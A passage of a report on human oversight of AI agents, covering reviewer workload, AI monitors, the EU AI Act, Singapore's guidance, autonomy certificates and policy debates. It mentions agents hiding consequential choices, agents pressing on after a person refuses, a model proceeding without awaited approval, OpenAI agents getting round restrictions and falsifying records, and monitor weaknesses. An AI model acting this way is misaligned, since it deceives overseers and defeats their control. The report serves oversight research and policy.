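A good selection should also make the reviewer's job easier. About one in 16 requests on the short list is harmful, compared with one in 250 overall, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. Reviewers would also make fewer mistaken refusals. If they refused 14% of harmless requests, as reviewers did with Hossain and colleagues' best display, they would refuse about 70 a day when reading all 500 requests but about three when reading the short list.

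### Using AI to choose what people review

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this kind of risk-based screening as the only approach that promises both few interruptions and high security. The paper reported in May 2026 that no product used this approach, though Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides whether to ask the user, seems to be an exception.

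AgentMonBench, an October 2026 benchmark, tests a difficult version of the selection problem. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to measure whether AI monitors could find consequential choices that an agent had made without telling the user. For example, an agent might score an experiment more leniently than planned, which changes what the result means.

The benchmark has three parts of 100 examples each. In one, the researchers removed requirements from a software project's documentation, and the monitor must find what the code does that the documentation no longer covers. In another, they made five changes to a program's behaviour that its existing tests do not detect. The last uses records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor must identify the decision that the user should have been asked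 to confirm.

Eight models took the test, first with the raw material and then with a tool that sorted the evidence into related groups. The tool usually helped, but in the real sessions even the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of cases. Monitors did worse on long sessions, which are the ones a person would least want to read. Averaged over three models without the tool, the rate fell from 67% for the shortest third of the sessions to 42% for the longest third.

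Sun and colleagues also checked for false alarms, using 50 real sessions that contained a decision the user should see and 50 that did not. As the last row of the table shows, the filter in the invented example could flag only about 23 of the 498 harmless requests if it had to put 80% of the harms on a list of 25.

| Monitor, with the sorting tool | Flagged when the user should be told | Flagged when there was no need |
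|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |
| Needed for the invented example | 80% | 5% |

None of the three comes close to the filter in the example. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so it would save a reviewer little time despite its high detection rate. The comparison is rough, because a questionable decision in a coding session is subtler than many harmful requests, and stronger models now exist. GLM-5.3 also did better on the altered programs, detecting 76% with 12% false alarms. Still, the example's 80% is an ambitious assumption, and a company should measure its own filter before relying on it.

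Filters work better when the user has stated a clear rule. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traced where each file's contents came from and blocked any action that broke the user's instructions or that it could not assess. Across 240 simulated attacks on two agents, it cut runs with harmful actions from 110 to 13 without any human review. The agents still completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, compared with 214 without the monitor. But the monitor depended on complete records, and with partial records one agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases the monitor cannot settle, which would reserve human attention for questions that need judgment.

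### Remedies for the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and some for the organisations that use agents:

- **Deliberate friction:** reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- **Fewer, better decisions:** the agent asks only about matters that need judgment, and presents related actions together.
- **Checks on the reviewer:** the organisation watches for falling review times and plants known errors to see who catches them.
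- **Training:** staff regularly do the work without AI, to keep the skill they need to judge it.
- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Role design:** reviewers have the relevant expertise and do not benefit from approving the work.

Planted errors look especially useful because they measure the catch rate directly. With only two real harms a day, the company in the example would wait weeks for a reliable estimate. If it planted ten harmless imitations a day, it would have 50 results after a working week, and this would add only five minutes of reading a day. The imitations would also make bad requests less rare, which might help reviewers stay alert. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that feedback helps reviewers. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results,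 although practice could also explain the improvement.

The paper acknowledges that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. It considers training necessary but not sufficient, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding. Nobody has tested the six groups together on people who supervise agents.

The paper also answers three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise an action. The second is that better tools may help, but explanations can also increase misplaced trust, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest. The third is that well-aligned models might need no oversight. The paper replies that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current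 safety rules already depend on human reviewers.

### What review costs

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey figure that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running a banking customer-service agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* presents this as typical of that one kind of agent but gives no sample or method. The figure excludes fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and maintenance staff. For tasks such as writing code, the model makes up a larger share of the cost.

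Oversight can make up a high share of a task's variable cost without being expensive. If a task costs $3 in review and $1 in model use, review is 75% of the variable cost. If the price of the model halves, that share rises to 86%, though review still costs $3.

McKinsey also describes opening a bank account with five to seven agents, overseen by two to four teams of people. The total cost still falls from about $50–150 per customer to $10–30. This illustration comes from a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, but it suggests that an agent can save money even when supervision is its largest running cost. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of customer onboarding runs, two to four times the share of requests on the short list above.

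### Why imperfect checkpoints may still be worth having

Reviewers can prevent harm even if they miss half the harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the most minimal display. Preventing that share of harmful actions could easily justify a short delay when an action is irreversible, and such actions made up only 0.8% of those in Anthropic's data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previews, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions in general, and asks developers to set rules for payments, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and outside messages. Refusals also have to be enforced, because some agents look for another way to proceed after a person refuses.

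Checkpoints also establish who is responsible. Pan accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. A recorded approval shows who allowed a payment and what that person knew at the time. Green's objection applies here, since a signature can shift blame onto a reviewer who had 30 seconds and a one-line description. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they have enough time and information to decide, and the authority to refuse.

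Requiring approval may also deter careless delegation. A manager who must sign for every large payment has a reason to give the agent a narrower task and a lower spending limit. This effect is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it. Managers might instead give the agent more authority because they feel safe knowing that somebody is checking. If the agent then attempted twice as many harmful actions, a checkpoint that stopped half of them would bring no net benefit.

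## The EU's oversight law and Singapore's guidance for agents

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, while Singapore advises companies on where an agent should stop and wait for a person. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets separate duties for a system's provider (usually the company that developed it) and its deployer (the organisation that uses it). A bank that buys an agent to assess loan applications is a deployer.

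### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

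The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| What the supervisor must be able to do | Example with a loan agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Staff know that the agent is poor at judging self-employed applicants, and notice if rejections suddenly double |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Staff remember that they may accept the agent's assessments too readily |
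| Interpret the output correctly | Staff know what a risk score of 70 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Staff can grant a loan that the agent refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Staff can halt the agent without losing any applications |

These abilities let a person monitor the agent, override it and interrupt it. They do not include approving each action, so under Article 14 the agent may reject an applicant before anyone has looked at the case.

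Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak. Supervisors need only be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness alone is unlikely to prevent it. The article also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch.

Article 14 requires advance approval for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

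Suppose each of them accepts 24% of false matches and rejects 14% of true ones, as people did with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If their errors are independent, both will accept only about 6% of false matches (0.24²), but at least one will reject 26% of true matches (1 − 0.86²). Two people looking at the same blurred image will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

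The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match there could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second person's check would be most valuable.

### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also:

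- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system accordingly;
- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when a system for one of the law's listed uses makes or helps to make decisions about them.

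There may be a gap between the two articles. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a provider must specify oversight measures but that the deployer doesn't have to carry them out. In their view, the deployer's duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and its duty to monitor requires only passive observation until a risk appears.

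The wording of Article 26 gives some support to the opposite view. It leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that deployers will implement those measures. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question.

### When the duties begin

Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them less than a week before that date through an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new starting dates, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the rules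 for existing systems.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education or credit | From December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 at the latest |

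The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The delay lasts 16 months for the listed uses. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR calculated in January, they would grow about 13-fold over those 16 months.

The exemption for existing systems could last much longer. Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months, and if authorities don't treat a new model as a significant change in design, a provider could keep improving an exempt agent for years.

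### Why a long-running agent may be exempt

Neither article, both of which cover only high-risk systems, applies to an agent merely because it runs for a long time or works independently. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as employment, education or the justice system. Even a simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. Autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but it doesn't make a system high-risk, so an agent that works alone for a week may be exempt.

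General-purpose agents are harder to classify because customers can use them for almost anything. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

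If a bank adapts such an agent to judge loan applicants, the bank becomes its provider under the law and takes on the design duties in Article 14. The original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If the developer did rule that out, the bank could have to explain the limits of a system it did not build, with only its contract to help it get the information.

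The 2026 amendments list a code for agentic AI among those for the organisations that check high-risk systems. This code does not create any duty to supervise agents.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply to the models behind many agents. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes assessing the risk of losing control of a model. The code lists a lack of human oversight as one source of this risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about how to control an agent, and nothing specific on emergency stops.

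### Difficulties in applying Article 14 to agents

Even for high-risk agents, Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 assumes control that is hard to achieve. Supervisors would have to understand an agent's behaviour in real time and have the technical means to stop or reverse its actions. Somebody has to choose the triggers for an automatic emergency stop in advance, but an agent may meet situations nobody foresaw. Returning to an earlier state doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

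Suppose staff stop an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database. The agent has not halted in a safe state, because the old software can't find the records that have moved and the new software can't find the rest.

The company could prevent this by keeping the old database intact until the agent has finished. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general solution from Google Cloud, "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. Undo stacks would work for database changes but not for emails or payments that have already gone out.

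Providers may also lack the information they are supposed to pass on under Article 14. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model needs to know how that model behaves, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the law's disclosure requirements for model developers too vague for this purpose. They add that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work by itself.

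These problems are serious, but they don't necessarily mean the law is wrong. If a provider cannot build an agent that people can understand and stop safely, keeping that agent out of courts and loan decisions may be the right result. The objection is stronger if the duties are so vague that a provider can comply on paper by adding a stop button, even if nobody knows when to use it.

### Singapore's government guidance

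Singapore has no general AI law. In 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital sector, published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", as quoted by Bengio and colleagues. It lists four triggers for human approval, shown here with invented examples.

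| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| High-stakes decision | Rejecting a mortgage application |
| Irreversible action | Deleting the only copy of a dataset |
| Outlier behaviour | Editing 1,000 files in an hour when the usual number is ten |
| Boundary set by the user | Spending more than $500 |

These triggers depend on what the agent is about to do, whereas the EU's duties depend on what the system is for. Under IMDA's framework, an agent could work for hours without interruption and then have to wait for human approval before deleting something. The trigger for outlier behaviour also helps with problems nobody listed in advance, though it requires somebody to know what normal behaviour looks like.

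IMDA has also published a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The study recommends running emergency stops on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this advice, since OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and falsified some of their own records.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, proposed additional guidelines on AI risk management that cover agents and apply to all financial institutions. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and apply stronger controls, including human oversight, to the riskier uses.

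MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence. But MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. A bank therefore has more reason to follow them than a software company has to follow IMDA's framework.

### The experts' principle on oversight

The Singapore Consensus is a separate document by experts, although Singapore's government organised the meeting that led to it and IMDA staff helped to produce it. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document. Its advice on supervision is in a companion report on agents, which draws partly on information from AI developers. Their input makes the advice more practical, but developers have a commercial interest in what counts as good practice.

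Under the companion report's principle on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can combine approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. The following table shows one way a company might apply the principle.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
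| **Low stakes** | Reformatting a draft: act freely, with occasional review | Sending routine emails: approve in batches |
| **High stakes** | Changing prices in an online shop: monitor and be ready to interrupt | Deleting a live database: approve each time |

Some products already use such a mixture. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

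A related principle, interruptibility, goes further than the EU's stop button. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to slow, pause or isolate an agent before they resort to shutting it off. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs should also repair the effects of its actions when necessary.

The companion report also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Reviewers would get fewer routine requests and have more time for important ones. However, the report covers agents that malfunction or are misused or compromised, but not agents that work as designed and effectively pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent might behave well until the organisation relaxed its checks.

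### Autonomy certificates and the limits of a good record

An organisation still has to decide how much evidence is enough to relax its checks. The autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose could help. It would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

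Such tests could show whether an agent waits for its user to reply. GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without a human reply, might not qualify for an approver-level certificate.

But the certificate would not show that an agent is safe to run without supervision. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by letting the agent attempt tasks by itself, then adding human help until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An agent that reached the threshold without help would count as fully autonomous. This tests capability, so an agent could get the highest rating even if it tends to behave dangerously.

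A good record at work has a similar weakness. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, and one task in 500 involves an irreversible action, its record contains only about six irreversible actions. By the same calculation as for clean test results, the agent could still be getting as many as 39% of irreversible actions badly wrong (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 irreversible actions without a failure, or 1.5 million tasks at the same rate. Simulated tasks could provide the evidence faster, but the agent might recognise that they were not real.

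An agent's record in one workplace may also be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, and a later one did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

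Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate whenever the agent's environment or technical specifications changed, with a faster procedure for minor updates. A new model should count as a major change because it may be less trustworthy than its predecessor, as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

A company should therefore relax approvals for one type of action at a time. Three thousand clean edits are a good reason to check fewer edits, but not to stop checking deletions. The company should also count every harmful request by the agent as a failure, even if a reviewer refused it, because otherwise a careful reviewer could make a dangerous agent look reliable.

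### Two agents under both sets of rules

In one hypothetical case, a bank's agent rejects loan applications from individuals and comes under the EU's high-risk rules when they start to apply. In another, a software company's agent spends three days rewriting the company's programs, and the agent's provider has properly excluded high-risk uses.

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's IMDA framework | Singapore Consensus |
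|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan agent** | | | |
| A person can override and stop it | Required from December 2027 | Advised | Advised |
| A person approves each rejection | Not required | Advised if the decision is high-stakes | Depends on the risk |
| **Software agent** | | | |
| A person can stop it | Not required | Advised | Advised, with a way to undo its work |
| A person approves irreversible changes | Not required | Advised | Advised |
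| A person approves every edit | Not required | Not generally advised | Considered impossible for long runs |

In the EU, the bank will have to appoint competent supervisors and tell applicants that it uses the agent. Its duty to monitor the agent counts as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The AI Act doesn't require a person to approve a rejection, but EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions of this kind. That right usually helps only applicants who know about it and ask for a person to intervene.

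In Singapore, a cautious bank would treat a rejection as high-stakes and have a person approve it. If the agent rejected 200 people a day and each review took four minutes, the reviews would take more than 13 hours a day, which is nearly full-time work for two people. The bank could instead have people approve only the borderline cases and review a sample of the rest, which the Consensus would allow if the risk were low enough.

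The AI Act has almost no specific human oversight requirements for the software agent, even though this agent runs for far longer. The company using it must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, as must companies using any other AI system. Nobody has to watch the agent or approve its changes, even if it is about to delete the only copy of an experiment, as the agent in an earlier example did.

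IMDA's framework recommends a checkpoint before that deletion. Such checkpoints would take little of a person's time. If the agent took 6,000 actions over three days and 0.8% of them were irreversible, the share in Anthropic's data, a person would have to approve 48 actions. At four minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. Skimming all 6,000 actions for 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. The agent might sit idle overnight waiting for some approvals, unless it had other work to do.

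Singapore's guidance therefore gives more useful advice on the software agent, but the company can ignore it without penalty. The EU's duties will be enforceable. For agents whose developer also built the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office will generally be able to impose fines, and daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company defies certain orders. The software company faces no such penalty for leaving its agent unsupervised for three days, because the AI Act doesn't require it to supervise the agent.

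## The dispute over making human supervision compulsory

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027.

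### What the Manchester Compact would cover

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

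Burnham is mainly concerned that AI companies may soon build new models with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also said it was highly uncertain.

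The announcement does not mention agents. Its first guardrail, being able to notice a problem and step in, describes monitoring, so an agent could comply without ever waiting for approval. The announcement also does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in, or whether an AI monitor that watches the agent and alerts somebody is enough. If a company ran an agent for eight days and nobody looked at it until the end, it could argue that it had kept control because somebody could have stopped the agent.

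Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham also promised to seek human control "at every level" of AI development. If that meant having people approve every step, it would already be impractical at OpenAI. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and those details may answer some of these questions.

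Few people know what form the compact will take, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. It says Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and start private talks instead, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he will outline his ideas there. The idea has some support outside Britain. The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, asked the G20 for a compact with "effective human oversight" a year earlier.

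Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The United States will be hard to persuade. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Washington might accept a statement of principles that creates no new body, but nobody could use it to make a company install a checkpoint.

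### The November dispute among AI leaders

Five days before Burnham spoke, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees agree.

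Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than the AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

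Other AI leaders had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them think it would be good.

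Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called government by AI "a terrible idea" and argued that critics were confusing it with the more ordinary case of an AI system completing a whole task by itself, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but that people may want to limit automation where it eliminates jobs too quickly, where they can't trust AI's work on AI safety, or where AI builds its own successors. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

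Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He has a point, because neither Altman's nor Wang's remarks commit their companies to making an agent stop for approval, but Amodei's post doesn't commit Anthropic to that either. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but he did not say where the limit should be.

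### Why the distinction matters for checkpoints

The AI leaders appear to agree that people should govern, but this leaves mostly open whether long-running agents should require human supervision, because those agents mostly complete tasks. A country could reject government by AI and still let agents work for weeks without asking anybody.

The distinction does help to separate two reasons for requiring a person's approval. The first is to catch mistakes. Requiring approval before an agent deletes a database, for example, is justified only if the reviewer prevents more harm than the delay and the wrong refusals cause. This reason does not apply in cases such as emergency braking, where waiting for a person would make the outcome worse. The second reason is legitimacy. Amodei argues that people should not give up self-determination even if an autocrat, or an AI, would decide faster or better.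 On that argument, a human judge should decide prison sentences even if an agent would make fewer errors.

Many small tasks can also add up to something close to governing. Suppose a public office gives an agent 10,000 benefit claims, and 5% of them depend on an ambiguous rule. If the agent reads the rule strictly, it sets a policy for 500 people that no official chose. Having a person approve every claim, at four minutes each, would take 667 hours. A single checkpoint where an official decides how to read the rule would return the choice to a person and take almost no time.

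### Four possible policies

The most restrictive policy is not to build fully autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face proposed it in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people give up. The highest level is an agent that can write and run new code by itself, beyond limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people rise with each level, and that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

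Their most striking example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. A machine with the authority to retaliate by itself might not have checked. Mitchell and Ghosh's later argument that agents wear down their supervisors further supports the policy.

Compulsory checkpoints would keep such agents legal but make them wait for a person's approval before any consequential or irreversible action. Singapore's government already recommends this. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion article, calls on Congress to set enforceable limits on agents' authority, and a required approval would be one such limit. The main argument for checkpoints is that they can prevent damage, such as the deletion of data, that a court could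 only compensate afterward. Limiting the rule to consequential or irreversible actions also avoids Anthropic's objection to approving every action.

A different approach, drawn from financial regulation, is to make a named person answerable for each agent. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank must record which senior manager is responsible for each main part of its business. Regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to stop the bank breaking a rule in his or her area. A company could keep a similar register of who chose each agent's permissions, who receives its alarms and who can stop it.

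Representative Josh Gottheimer has made a related argument in Congress. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes him comparing agents to cars without licence plates, whose drivers nobody can identify after a crash. At OpenAI in June, an alarm went off and staff let the agents continue. A named person who was personally answerable for the run might have helped, because they would have had a strong reason to find out what the alarm meant.

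Governments could instead leave supervision to companies and require them either to pay for harm or to disclose how they manage risks. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, takes the liability approach to hacking by agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

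The advantage of liability is that companies can choose how to supervise their agents. A company knows its own agents better than a legislator does, so it can assign human reviewers to the work where they prevent the most damage. If automatic monitors became better than human reviewers, the company could switch to them without waiting for a new law.

### The same objections to each policy

**Reviewers cannot keep up.** This is a serious problem for checkpoints, though the time agents spend waiting may matter more than the reviewers' workload. The software agent in the earlier example needed 48 approvals over three days. If a person took two hours to answer each request and the agent had nothing else to do, it would wait 96 hours, extending the three-day job to a week. If each answer took ten minutes, it would wait only eight hours. Grouping related requests would shorten the wait further.

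This objection also applies to other policies. If developers built only agents that leave people some control, more agents would need a person's attention. A named supervisor cannot follow thousands of actions either, so the supervisor's duty would have to cover the agent's permissions and the response to alarms. Liability doesn't depend on quick reviewers, but it deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A start-up with $2 million in assets could pay at most 2% of $100 million in damage. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would reduce that problem.

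Companies and their agents could evade a supervision rule by staying just outside its definitions. If the rule covered agents that run for more than 24 hours, a company could restart its agent every 23 hours. If it covered payments above $500, an agent could split a $600 payment into six payments of $100. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. A checkpoint rule could likewise apply to the total of related payments, and it could depend on what an action does instead of how long the agent has been running.

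A ban on full autonomy is harder to define. A broad definition would ban widely used coding agents, which already write and run new code all day, while a narrow one would ban almost nothing, because nearly every agent has some limits set in advance. It is simple to verify that a company has named a supervisor, but the company could choose a junior employee with no power to stop the agent. Britain's regime guards against this by having regulators approve senior managers. Under liability rules, lawyers would argue over words such as "reasonable", but a court would interpret those words with the facts of the case in front of it.

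**Costs favour large firms.** The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that some technology executives and investors argue the biggest AI companies' warnings could lead to rules that protect them from smaller competitors. Their argument was about plans to slow AI development, but supervision also has fixed costs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least five people on 40-hour weeks. A company with ten employees could not afford five reviewers, though one with thousands of agents easily could.

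If the law required human approval but set no short deadline for it, a small company could let its agent wait until morning. Naming a supervisor would cost the company almost nothing, since the owner is the obvious choice. Large firms can absorb liability more easily because they can pay for insurance and lawyers. Lawmakers can also adjust duties to a company's size, but this works badly if a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large one's.

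**Competitors elsewhere may not comply.** Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsors the agent-tracking bill with Gottheimer, warns that if America slows down while others speed up, "we get someone else's AI". This objection is weaker for agents that customers use, because a country can apply its rules to every agent used there, including imported ones, as the EU does with its AI Act. Foreign developers would then have no advantage in that market.

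The objection is stronger for AI research, where a developer that believes it is in a race may resist even a short delay. A ban would slow such a developer far more than a few approvals a day would. International agreement would help. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though President Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much with a country he considers behind.

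### Federal law and bills in Congress

No federal law requires a person to supervise a general-purpose agent. The Trump administration relies on voluntary measures, including a June 2026 executive order that asks companies to submit models for government review 30 days before release, as The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

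The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access technical systems in unexpected ways. This is relevant to the July attack, but a company could try to meet the standard with automatic monitors alone.

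Several bills would create legal duties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) covers the proposed shutdown powers, and CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* covers Senator Mark Warner's plan.

| Proposal | Main effect | Human role during an agent's run |
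|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Audits of developers; the commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | None specified |
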